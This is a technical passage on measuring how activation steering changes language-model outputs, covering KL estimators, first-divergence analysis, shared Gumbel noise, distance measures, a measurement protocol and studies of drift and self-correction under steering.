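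Teacher forcing takes one forward pass per model for each text and involves no sampling, but it tests only the contexts in that text. If a bridge feature has its largest effect after the word "bridge" and the text never mentions bridges, teacher forcing won't measure that effect.

### The chain rule

Let $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ be the probabilities that the unsteered and steered models write the text $y=y_1\dots y_T$. Each is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum over tokens. Averaging that sum over texts from the steered model gives the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole texts:

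$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\Big[\sum_{t}\ln\frac{q(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}\Big]=\sum_{t}\mathbb E_{y_{<t}\sim q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The second step holds the prefix $y_{<t}$ fixed and averages over the token $y_t$, which by definition gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. The remaining average is over prefixes sampled from the steered model.

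A two-token example shows why the source of the prefixes matters. The first token is "road" or "bridge", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without steering and 0.5 each with steering. The KL divergence at the first token is 0.51 nats. At the second token, we assume the divergence is 0.1 nats after "road" and 1.0 after "bridge".

| Source of the prefix | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
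| Steered model | 0.51 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.55 | 1.06 |
| Unsteered model | 0.51 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.19 | 0.70 |

Only the first row is the KL divergence between the two distributions over texts. The second row is the average that teacher forcing on unsteered text would give, and it underestimates that divergence by a third.

For weak steering, the two totals agree up to a difference of order α³, because the KL divergence at each token grows as α² and the probabilities of the prefixes change only in proportion to α. Entesari and colleagues prove a matching result for the gradient of the total, for vectors added just before the map to logits and texts of a fixed length. They warn that this result does not guarantee accuracy for large interventions, which steering usually needs.

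### Estimating the total from samples

Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so the total has to be estimated from samples. The obvious method is to sample $M$ texts from the steered model, compute $\ln q(y)-\ln p(y)$ for each, and take the average. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy.

The earlier example with "city", "river" and "bridge" shows where the noise comes from. Steering changed their probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, a KL divergence of 0.35 nats. A single draw from the steered distribution gives an estimate of −0.69 for "city", 0 for "river" or 1.39 for "bridge", with a standard deviation of 0.89. The estimate is negative in 30% of draws, even though a KL divergence can't be negative.

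Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, remove the part of this noise that comes from drawing the token. They still sample texts, but at every position they compute the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid y^{(m)}_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid y^{(m)}_{<t})\big)$$

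In the three-token example, this gives 0.35 every time. In longer texts, some noise remains because different samples have different prefixes. The estimate is never negative, and Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is at most that of the simple average. It requires little extra computation because both models already produce the full distribution at every position.

One test compared estimators on a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning for positive film reviews, using 512 prompts. The KL divergence averaged 6.76 nats. With one sampled text per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the simple average of log-ratios and 0.11 for the exact per-token version, so the simple average needs about twice as many texts for the same precision. Many reinforcement-learning libraries use a third estimator, which adds $p(y)/q(y)-1$ to each log-ratio to keep it from going negative. Its standard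 deviation was much higher, at 2.54, and its average was 6.28, because a few texts had an enormous $p(y)/q(y)$.

Sampling settings also affect the KL divergence. Some samplers discard unlikely tokens before drawing. If the steered model generates a token that the unsteered sampler would have discarded, the divergence is infinite. It is safer to sample from the full distribution and use the same temperature for both models.

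### Direction and length

Reversing the direction of the KL divergence changes both the prefixes and the kind of difference that counts most. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ uses prefixes from steered texts and is large when the steered model writes things the unsteered model would rarely write. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ uses prefixes from unsteered texts and is large when steering rules out things the unsteered model would normally write.

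If 1% of a model's normal answers mention a bridge, and steering makes it write only those answers in their usual proportions, then $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, because every steered answer is 100 times as likely as before. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite, because 99% of the normal answers have become impossible. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is therefore better for checking whether steered text still looks like something the model could have written, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ for checking what the model can no longer write.

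Teacher forcing can therefore give an unbiased estimate of the reversed total if the unsteered model samples the fixed texts and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is summed over the positions. Combining unsteered prefixes with $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, as in the second row of the road-and-bridge table, gives neither total.

Entesari and colleagues used this mixed version to compare steering methods on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, with 100 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. They state that it differs from the KL divergence between whole texts. The sums were 47.5 nats for their own method, 162.2 for steering without a penalty and 303.9 for a competing method. Given the 512-token limit, these sums average at least 0.09, 0.32 and 0.59 nats per token.

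A total KL divergence is hard to interpret without the number of tokens it was summed over. A steady 0.05 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 100 tokens and 25 over 500. Dividing by the length gives an average rate, but it doesn't show where the change occurred, since 5 nats over 100 tokens could also come from a single early token. Steering can also make answers shorter or longer, which changes the total even at a constant rate. A useful report therefore includes the total, the number of tokens and a plot of the KL divergence at each position.

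### First divergence

The position of the first token at which two texts differ is easier to interpret than a number of nats. It depends on how the experimenter pairs the texts. When both models have the same prefix, the best pairing gives them the same next token with probability $1-\mathrm{TV}$, where TV is the total variation distance between their predictions. If TV is 0.02 at every token, the chance that the texts are still identical after $n$ tokens is

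$$(1-0.02)^n$$

If steering has a 1 in 50 chance of changing each token, the probability that the steered and unsteered texts are still identical falls to one half after about 34 tokens and to 0.36 after 50, so most pairs diverge within a paragraph.

One can estimate this curve without generating steered text. In a text sampled from the unsteered model, the best pairing keeps each token with probability $\min(1,\,q/p)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the token's probabilities in that context under the unsteered and steered models. Multiplying these factors up to a given position gives the chance that the steered copy is still identical there, and averaging over many texts gives the curve. In the three-token example, the factor is 0.5 for "city" and 1 for the other two, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7, which equals $1-\mathrm{TV}$.

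Steered and unsteered generations can split early even when the two distributions over texts are close. For example, 50 tosses of a fair coin can be compared with 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads 52% of the time. The total variation distance is 0.02 per toss, so even if each pair of tosses is made to match as often as possible, the two sequences differ somewhere 64% of the time. But the total variation distance between the distributions of whole sequences is only about 0.11, and someone who sees one sequence can correctly guess which coin produced it at most 56% of the time. First divergence measures how soon steering changes the text, and the KL divergence is a better measure of how recognisable the change is.

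Independent sampling makes texts split much sooner. If three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two unsteered runs pick the same one with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If every token were this uncertain, only 2% of unsteered pairs would still agree after five tokens. Comparing one sampled steered answer with one sampled unsteered answer therefore measures mostly chance. Greedy decoding, repeated sampling and shared random noise are three ways to avoid this problem.

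### Greedy decoding and rounding errors

Greedy decoding has no randomness, so in principle any difference between the two texts comes from steering. But the text changes only when the most likely token changes. In the earlier example with "viaduct", "bridge" and "city", steering at α = 1 lowered the probability of "city" from 0.84 to 0.51, and greedy decoding would still choose "city". When two tokens are almost tied, though, even a tiny disturbance can change which one is chosen.

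Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, show how small a disturbance can change greedy outputs. They ran the same models on the same prompts and hardware, changing only the 16-bit number format from BF16 to FP16. Across six models and three benchmarks, this changed 49% to 100% of the outputs. For TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), 59 of 100 answers to mathematics problems changed. In those 59 answers, the median gap between the top two logits at the measured step was about 0.00001, and 30 had exact ties. The median gap was 5.9 in the answers that stayed the same. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, switching the format changed whether the final answer was correct on 19% of problems.

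The typical rounding error in a TinyLlama logit was about 0.026. If a steering vector shifted the logits by similar random amounts, we would expect it to change about the same share of greedy texts as rounding error does. By the variance formula, the KL divergence would be only about $\tfrac12\times0.026^2$, or 0.0003 nats per token. A high rate of greedy divergence is therefore weak evidence that an intervention is strong.

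Outputs can also change within one number format. The result of floating-point addition depends slightly on the order of the operations, which can change with the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together. According to LMSYS's post on the inference program SGLang, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), varying batch sizes are the largest source of this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy BF16 runs varied by up to 9% in accuracy and up to 9,000 tokens in length when only the hardware and batch size changed.

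SGLang addresses the problem with a deterministic mode whose calculations don't depend on the batch size. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues) points out that this mode adds a fixed overhead, while turning off batching makes serving much slower. A steering experiment can usually avoid the problem by running both conditions on the same hardware, in the same format and with the same batches.

Running the full steering code with α = 0 checks the rest of the set-up. The code adds a vector of length zero, so the output should match the unsteered model's token for token. If it doesn't, the code may be dropping the SAE's reconstruction error or mixing up token positions. Passing this test doesn't rule out near-ties, because adding exactly zero leaves the arithmetic unchanged. To detect them, the experimenter has to record the gap between the top two logits wherever the steered and unsteered texts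 split.

### Many samples and a baseline

Most people use chat models with sampling, so a greedy text is only one of the answers that matter. The alternative is to sample many texts in each condition and compare the differences between conditions with those within each condition. If $D$ is any distance between two texts, the excess distance is

$$E=\mathbb E\,D(\text{steered},\text{unsteered})-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,D(\text{unsteered},\text{unsteered}')-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,D(\text{steered},\text{steered}')$$

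where the prime marks a second, independent text from the same condition and prompt. If steering has no effect, $E$ is zero on average.

Suppose steered and unsteered answers differ by 0.80 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while two unsteered answers differ by 0.75. Most of the 0.80 is ordinary variation. The excess distance must also account for variation among steered answers, because steering often makes them more alike. If two steered answers differ by only 0.40, the excess distance is 0.80 minus the average of 0.75 and 0.40, or 0.225. Subtracting the unsteered baseline alone would give 0.05.

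To test whether $E$ could be due to chance, one can repeatedly shuffle the labels "steered" and "unsteered" among the answers to each prompt and recompute $E$. Extra prompts are usually more informative than extra answers per prompt, because even a thousand answers to one prompt show only the effect on that prompt.

### Sharing the random noise

Sampling needs random numbers, and an experimenter can give both models the same ones. The Gumbel-max trick makes this easy. For each token $i$ in the vocabulary, the program draws a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, converts it to Gumbel noise, adds it to the logit and takes the largest total:

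$$G_i=-\ln(-\ln u_i),\qquad \text{next token}=\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i+G_i)$$

This chooses each token with exactly its softmax probability. All the chance is now in $G$, so the program can reuse $G$ with the steered logits. Here is one draw for the three-token example:

| | city | river | bridge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.11 | 0.30 | 2.10 | |
| Unsteered logit plus noise | 2.90 | 1.40 | 2.10 | city |
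| Steered logit plus noise | 2.21 | 1.40 | 3.49 | bridge |

With α = 0, the two texts are identical by construction, barring rounding errors. With weak steering, they stay identical until the logits change enough that a different token is chosen.

Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, derive exactly how often the two choices match:

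$$\Pr[\text{match}]=\sum_j\frac{1}{\sum_i\max(p_i/p_j,\;q_i/q_j)}\;\ge\;\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{1+\mathrm{TV}}$$

The sum over $j$ covers tokens that have a positive probability under both distributions. For the three-token example, the formula gives 0.63:

| How the two tokens are drawn | Steered and unsteered match | Two unsteered runs match |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| With shared Gumbel noise | 0.63 | 1 |
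| With the best possible pairing | 0.70 | 1 |

Shared noise slightly exaggerates the effect. The probability of "river" is 0.3 in both conditions, but "river" changes to "bridge" in about 7% of all draws, and "city" changes to "river" equally often.

If TV is 0.02 at every token, the bound guarantees a match with probability at least 0.961. At that rate, half the pairs would still be identical after about 17 tokens, compared with 34 under the best pairing. Daliri and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the bound in every case if each side draws its token without seeing the other's distribution. They tested Gumbel noise on the predictions of two Gemma models, with 27 billion and 2 billion parameters, over 32 tokens per query and with 20,000 draws for each pair of predictions. The match rate was typically above the bound and often close to the best possible.

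A steering experiment has access to both distributions, so it could use the best pairing. Shared noise has the advantage that each text depends only on its own model and the noise. An experimenter can therefore generate one text at each of ten steering strengths from the same noise, compare any two, and add an eleventh strength without changing the first ten texts.

Shared noise can also reduce the number of samples needed to reach the same conclusions, by up to 75% on the benchmarks in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025). But when people compared answers in pairs, the ranking of three or more models could depend on whether the noise was shared or independent, even with unlimited samples. Win rates measured with shared noise and with independent noise are therefore not interchangeable.

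### Replaying a text that already exists

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, extend shared noise to texts whose noise nobody recorded. They want to know what a particular sentence would have been if the altered model had written it with the same luck. Their method infers noise that could have produced the sentence and then replays it. At each position:

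1. Run the unaltered model on the preceding text to get the logits $\ell$.
2. Draw the winning total for the observed token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\ln\sum_i e^{\ell_i}$.
3. Draw the total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by its own logit and cut off at the winning total, so that no other token can win.
4. Subtract the logits from the totals, which leaves the noise.

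The altered model then reuses this noise to generate a new text, and draws fresh noise if the text runs past the end of the original. In the three-token example, if the observed token is "city", step 2 could give a winning total of 2.90, and step 3 could give 1.40 and 2.10. Subtracting the logits leaves the same noise as in the table above, so the steered model would have written "bridge".

They used this to look for side effects in GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B. One intervention steered attention outputs towards honesty, and another changed representations of male biographies to match the mean and covariance of those of female biographies. They also tested instruction tuning and two single-fact edits, which placed the Louvre in Rome and koalas in New Zealand. For each altered model, the original model continued the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens. The prompts had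 nothing to do with the interventions, so a perfectly targeted change would have left nearly all the continuations unchanged.

None of the interventions did so. The fact edits changed the text least, with a normalised edit distance of 10% to 15%. Even on relevant sentences, they changed more than the intended fact. In one example, the edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, but also changed its founding year from 1308 to 1108 and its founder from a Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian. After the replay, 45% of the 75 sentences that originally placed the Louvre in Paris still did.

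Replaying the noise without an intervention reproduces the original sentence, so changes that appear with an intervention are good evidence that it affects unrelated text. They are weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because in a 25-token continuation a change at token 3 can alter almost everything that follows, while the same change at token 23 can alter only the last two tokens. The result also depends on using Gumbel noise to draw the tokens. Other ways of drawing them give the same probabilities but pair the texts differently, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities alone can't determine which pairing is right.

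*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses the same replay to rewrite student essays, but multiplies the recovered noise by a factor β. A larger β keeps the new essay closer to the original. For measurement, β should stay at 1, because multiplying Gumbel noise by β changes the probabilities in the same way as sampling at temperature β.

### Distances after the split

Once the steered and unsteered texts diverge, their positions no longer correspond, and the experimenter has to choose how to compare them. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) study how small changes to a prompt's embedding grow. They note that there is no canonical distance for hidden states or meanings, so they use several distances and check that the conclusions agree.

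| Distance | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other | Paraphrases count as large changes, and "not" as a small one |
| Embedding distance | One vector for the meaning of each text | Changes in wording, single facts, and often negation |
| Hidden-state cosine | Internal states at the same position | One inserted word shifts everything after it |
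| Dynamic time warping | Internal states after the best alignment in order | Repetition, and differences in pace |
| Feature-firing divergence | How often each SAE feature is active | The order of ideas, and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct |

Edit distance needs no model and is easy to reproduce, but it is a poor measure of meaning. "The bridge is open" and "You can cross the bridge" mean nearly the same thing but share only two words, while adding one word to the first sentence gives "The bridge is not open", which means the opposite. If two generations split early, their edit distance soon approaches that of two unrelated answers, so it is most useful for short texts and for pairs sampled with shared noise.

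Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings to check whether steering brings a badly instructed model's answers back towards normal ones. They also compute the average of $-\ln p$ for the steered text under the unsteered model with a normal system prompt. This cross-entropy is easy to confuse with the KL divergence. With the same prompt for both models and texts sampled from $q$, the two are related by

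$$\text{cross-entropy}=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+H(q)$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the steered model's own distribution. If steering makes the model more predictable, $H(q)$ falls, and the cross-entropy can stay the same or even fall while the KL divergence rises.

The steered model's residual stream contains the added vector $\alpha d$, so its hidden states differ from the unsteered model's even when the two texts are identical. Running both finished texts through the unsteered model and comparing those states removes this effect. The comparison then reflects only what the texts say and how the unsteered model responds to them.

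Dynamic time warping (DTW) deals with inserted words by matching each state in one sequence to one or more states in the other, without going backwards. If $C_{ij}$ is the distance between state $i$ of one text and state $j$ of the other, the cheapest alignment up to that point costs

$$D_{ij}=C_{ij}+\min(D_{i-1,j},\,D_{i,j-1},\,D_{i-1,j-1})$$

If each state is a single number, comparing the first three positions of the sequences 0, 1, 2 and 0, 0, 1, 2 one by one gives a total difference of 2. DTW gives 0, because it matches the single 0 in the first sequence to both zeros in the second. For the same reason, it also gives 0 for 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2. A text that gets stuck on its last idea can therefore look almost unchanged, which is a serious weakness because strong steering often causes repetition. Jaca and colleagues also use the discrete Fréchet distance, which takes the largest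 gap along the best alignment instead of the sum, so one odd token can determine the whole result.

*Towards Interpretable and Inference-Optimal COT Reasoning with Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Generation* (2025) applies DTW to SAE representations and averages the distance from each generated text to the closest original text. A model that wrote the same good answer every time would score well, so the paper also measures the diversity of the generated texts.

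The last option does not use alignment. For each SAE feature, one computes the JS divergence between the shares of steered and unsteered texts in which it is active, as Morise did to choose features for steering. The features with the largest divergences suggest what has changed, which none of the other distances can do. But summing the divergences over thousands of features also sums their sampling noise. With $n$ texts in each condition, a reasonably common feature contributes about $1/(4n)$ nats even if nothing has changed. For 10,000 such features and 500 texts per condition, the total is about 5 nats, so this measure also needs a baseline computed between two unsteered sets.

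### A measurement protocol

1. **Fix the set-up.** Record the SAE, layer, steered positions, unit of strength, number format, hardware, batch size, temperature and maximum length. Sample from the full distribution. Use some prompts where the steering should have an effect and some where it shouldn't.

2. **Run the steering code with α = 0.** The greedy output should match the untouched model's exactly, as should the sampled output when the noise is the same. Fix any difference before going on.

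3. **Measure the direct effect by teacher forcing.** Let the unsteered model sample texts, run both models over them, and record $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ and TV at every position. The sum estimates the reversed KL divergence between whole texts.

4. **Measure the total effect on the steered model's own texts.** Let the steered model write several texts per prompt and compute the exact $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ at every position. Report the total, the average length and the plot by position, which also shows whether the difference grows as the text goes on.

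5. **Generate pairs with shared Gumbel noise.** Plot the share of pairs that are still identical after each number of tokens. With 100 independent pairs, a share of 0.36 has a standard error of about 0.05. For greedy pairs, also report the gap between the top two logits at the split.

6. **Sample independently in both conditions.** Compute the excess distance with at least two measures that miss different things, such as embedding distance and feature-firing divergence. Run all the texts through the unsteered model before comparing internal states or features.

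7. **Repeat the measurements with random directions.** Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, raised the rate of one behaviour in a Llama model from 0% to 86% with a chosen direction, while a random direction of equal length changed nothing. Equal length is the minimum requirement. Many random directions barely affect the output, so a second set should have the same KL divergence as the real vector.

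8. **Calculate the uncertainty over prompts.** Resample whole prompts, not single tokens or answers, since answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence.

9. **Score the intended change separately.** All of these distances count wanted and unwanted changes alike. A judge or classifier has to determine whether the text now expresses the concept, and the prompts where steering should have had no effect give an estimate of the side effects.

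## What happens along a steered generation

Steering can change a model's activations for dozens of tokens before it changes the text. Under greedy decoding, the text stays the same until the shift in the logits is larger than the gap between the top two tokens. Suppose steering raises the second-ranked token's logit by 0.4 relative to the top token's at every position, and the gaps at the first four positions are 3.1, 1.8, 2.4 and 0.3. The steered and unsteered runs then have the same first three tokens and differ at the fourth. After that, the two runs process different text, which can make them differ much more than the steering vector did directly.

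### A hidden difference, then a jump

Jaca and colleagues studied how small perturbations develop during generation in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with greedy decoding. They added tiny random vectors to the prompt's embeddings, rather than steering the model, and compared the internal states of pairs of runs as the text grew. In about 90% of pairs, both runs first produced identical tokens while the distance between their states stayed small or shrank. Then one token differed, and the distance jumped and soon levelled off.

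The jump comes from the choice of token. Within a single forward pass, the disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level in the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to that of the original disturbance (fitted exponent 0.993), so the network itself responded smoothly.

Only attention can carry a disturbance from one position to later ones. To test its role, the researchers restricted attention to the most recent tokens. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, they never diverged, because identical new tokens filled the window before the disturbed prompt could change the output. With long windows, they diverged after a delay. A model that can attend to its whole prompt may therefore show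 the effect of a prompt edit only much later in the answer.

In a chaotic system with continuous states, a small difference grows on average as

$$d(t)\approx d_0e^{\lambda t}$$

where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. With λ = 0.1 per token, the difference would grow 2.7-fold every ten tokens. Jaca and colleagues fitted this formula to their runs, but it generally fitted poorly because most of the growth came in jumps. They conclude that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of one global exponent, and they use the distribution of first-divergence times instead. Distances between sentence embeddings rose more smoothly, since each embedding covers many tokens, so a gradual curve of that kind can hide a sudden split.

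Feature directions may behave differently from random disturbances. These experiments disturbed the prompt once, whereas steering usually intervenes at every token. Later layers also respond strongly to only a few directions, and a random vector has little component along them. After the split, steered texts should drift towards the same concept, which we wouldn't expect of randomly disturbed texts. We expect the hidden phase and the jump to carry over to steering, but not their timing.

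### Growth rates in a continuous loop

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, did find positive exponents under steering, but in a different kind of generation. Instead of choosing a token, the program feeds back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

$$x_{n+1}=E^\top\mathrm{softmax}\big(z_\alpha(x_n)/T\big)$$

The rows of $E$ are the token embeddings, $z_\alpha$ are the steered logits and $T$ is the temperature. The model's input is a fixed prompt followed by this single vector. Each new vector replaces the last, so the context never grows.

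The most detailed tests used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and a dense vector for philosophy, added after layer 12 at every position. Changing the temperature or the steering strength moved the loop between a repeating cycle and chaos. One grid covered strengths from about 6% to 8% of the typical length of the residual stream. In this grid, 30% of cells counted as chaotic, meaning that the exponent was above 0.001 and the loop had no cycle of up to 32 steps. In a random sample of these chaotic cells, 74% stayed chaotic for 100,000 steps. Jones found both repeating cycles and chaos in all three model families tested.

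The derivative of the loop shows how steering can cause this. For a model that uses the same embeddings for input and output, it is

$$DF=\frac1T\,\Sigma_p\,J$$

where $J$ is the derivative of the network's final hidden state with respect to its input, and $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token distribution. If only two tokens compete, $\Sigma_p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when they are tied and 0.0099 when one has a probability of 99%, so at the same temperature a tie amplifies a small difference about 25 times as much. In the 0.5B model, the growth that steering added came mainly from this competition between tokens.

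When two tokens are almost equally likely, ordinary generation still picks one, so a small difference in probability either disappears from the next input or produces a different word. Jones notes that sampled generation with a growing context is a different system from this continuous feedback loop. The exponents are good evidence that steering can destabilise the loop, but they don't measure how fast sampled texts separate.

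*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a review by Farid (2026), treats the passage through layers, the steps of training and the production of tokens as three separate processes, each with its own time. Farid uses "generation" for the ordinary process in which each sampled token joins the context. The context always gets longer, so it never returns to an earlier state, and a "loop" can only mean that recent tokens repeat. An exponent measured across layers does not directly measure growth along the text. Jaca and colleagues' greedy runs are closer to ordinary generation than Jones's loop is, but they yielded no reliable exponent.

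Strong steering often ends in repetition. Farid also studied how unsteered GPT-2 and Pythia models escape from it. The chance of escape at each step depends on the logit gap $\Delta$ between the repeated token and the most likely alternative, roughly as $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The expected number of escapes in $N$ tokens reaches one at a temperature of about $\Delta/\ln N$. For a gap of 5, that temperature is 1.09 for 100 tokens and 0.72 for 1,000. If steering widened the gap by 1, escapes at $T=1$ would be 2.7 times rarer. In the tested models, the gap also grew as the loop repeated, before levelling off.

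### One push at a single token

Morise tested how long the effect of a single intervention lasts by adding a DESSIRT vector at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at one token position in a prepared text. Morise then recorded which SAE features were active at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31, and computed the JS divergence between their frequencies and those in the target texts. The experiment covered 200 texts with four positions each.

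At every layer, the divergence followed a roughly parabolic curve as the steering strength changed, with its minimum at similar strengths. The steering therefore had a regular effect through the 15 layers that followed. The heights of the curves can't be compared across layers because each layer has its own SAE.

Morise also measured layer 16 at the next token. The curve had almost the same shape as before, but the measurement pooled four tokens, including the steered one. Allowing for that overlap, Morise judged that little of the effect carried over. In a second condition, Morise replaced the next prepared token with the one the model chose at the steered position, and the curve hardly changed. Morise concludes that a continuous effect needs repeated steering.

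The measurement at layer 16 is weak evidence for that conclusion. Steering at one layer can't change that layer's state at later positions unless the text changes, so any direct effect on those positions would appear only in the layers above. A better test would measure layers 20 to 31 at the next token. The second condition also lets the model choose only one token, so it doesn't show how a changed word affects the rest of a freely generated text.

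Brief edits can have lasting effects in other settings. Bao and colleagues put a concept into whole answers by steering four prompt tokens, with vectors trained for those positions. Measured per-token KL divergence has generally been largest in the first generated tokens.

### Restarting while steering continues

A steered answer can also return to its original topic. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this Endogenous Steering Resistance. In their example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered with a feature direction for body positions. The answer began with standing, sitting and lying, and scored 0 out of 100. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation that scored 75, although it still included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

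The main experiment steered answers to 38 requests for explanations, such as how to organise a closet, with SAE features unrelated to the requests. The researchers excluded features that were strongly active in normal answers or had abstract labels. They added one decoder direction at every generated token and tuned its strength so that first attempts scored about 30 on average. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored each attempt and counted a new attempt only after an explicit restart.

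Llama-3.3-70B restarted and ended with a better score than its first attempt in 3.8% of all steered answers. The rate was below 1% for each of four smaller Llama and Gemma models. The five models differ in size, architecture and training, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

| Llama-3.3-70B, steered | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
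|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 matched random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Prompt asks the model to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Restarts were most common at strengths slightly below the tuned value. Weaker steering left little to correct, while stronger steering made the text repetitive. The SAE came from layer 50, but the researchers steered at layer 33, partly because restarts were clearer there. This mismatch is unlikely to explain the effect, since vectors computed from Wikipedia articles at layer 33 gave a similar rate of 3.6% (95% confidence interval 2.0% to 6.5%).

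The researchers found the 26 features by pairing each question with either its own answer or another question's, and looking for features whose activity differed between the two. They first called these features off-topic detectors, but renamed them "self-correction-associated" after reviewers' comments. Only 14 of the 26 were significantly more active on mismatched answers, and some of the features' labels concern document formatting or system messages.

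Removing the 26 features lowered the rate of successful restarts by 27%, or about 50 answers out of nearly 4,900. First attempts scored about the same, and removing random features with similar activity had no such effect. This is fairly good evidence that the set as a whole contributes to restarts. The check on 20 new questions is much weaker. The paper's text reports a reduction of 30% to 45%, but its table shows a fall from 5.0% to 3.8% for the full set, a 24% reduction. With about 240 answers per condition, that is a difference of three answers.

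### Why the model restarts

In the latest version of their paper, McKenzie and colleagues no longer need an internal monitor to explain the restart. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had the unsteered model continue them. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In matched runs with steering throughout, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

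The off-topic text alone is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes the correction less successful. It is less certain whether steering also makes restarts rarer, because the selection of long off-topic answers excluded those with early restarts, and the overall restart rate under steering, 7.4%, falls within the range seen without steering.

The other question is how the answer stays on topic afterwards. On-topic words in the context should help, so the researchers compared three kinds of steered text, using 447 answers that had recovered:

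| Text scored | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| Steered answer with no prefix | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of a clean, on-topic prefix | 30.4 |
| Steered text after the model's own restart | 54.5 |

The clean prefix was as long as the text after the restart, but it produced only about half the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may provide better context, or that the act of correcting may engage additional mechanisms.

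Selection could also explain part of the gap. The 447 answers are in the sample because their final attempts had improved, while the continuations of clean prefixes weren't selected for success. A fairer test would generate several new continuations from just after each restart and score all of them. Without such a test, the result is only weak evidence for resistance beyond the influence of the text.

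Prompting the model to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic quadrupled the rate of restarts, and about the same share of them led to successful corrections. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on artificial corrections also produced more restarts, but the share that helped did not rise.

When a steered answer recovers partway through, an average over the whole answer can hide how different its two halves are. Recovery also limits what first divergence can show, since a steered answer may diverge from the normal one early and still end up answering the question.

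### Choosing when to steer

If a text is already moving in the intended direction, another push may only damage it. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, therefore fix a budget, meaning the share of generated tokens to steer, and compare rules for spending it. At token $t$, the edit is

$$h_t'=h_t+m_t\,\alpha v,\qquad m_t\in\{0,1\}$$

where $v$ combines the decoder directions of ten features. The strength α is fixed, so the methods differ only in when $m_t$ is 1. To measure progress, they use $u=v$ when steering should add a behaviour and $u=-v$ when it should remove one. A larger $u\cdot h_t$ then always means that the activation is closer to the goal.

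Their simpler rule, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), steers wherever this projection is low:

$$m_t=1\quad\text{if}\quad u\cdot h_t\le\tau$$

The threshold τ sets the budget, which is the share of tokens that CFP steers. If five tokens have projections of 12, 3, 9, 1 and 10 and the budget is 40%, CFP steers the second and fourth because their projections are the lowest. The selection does not depend on whether a low value is a brief dip or part of a longer drift.

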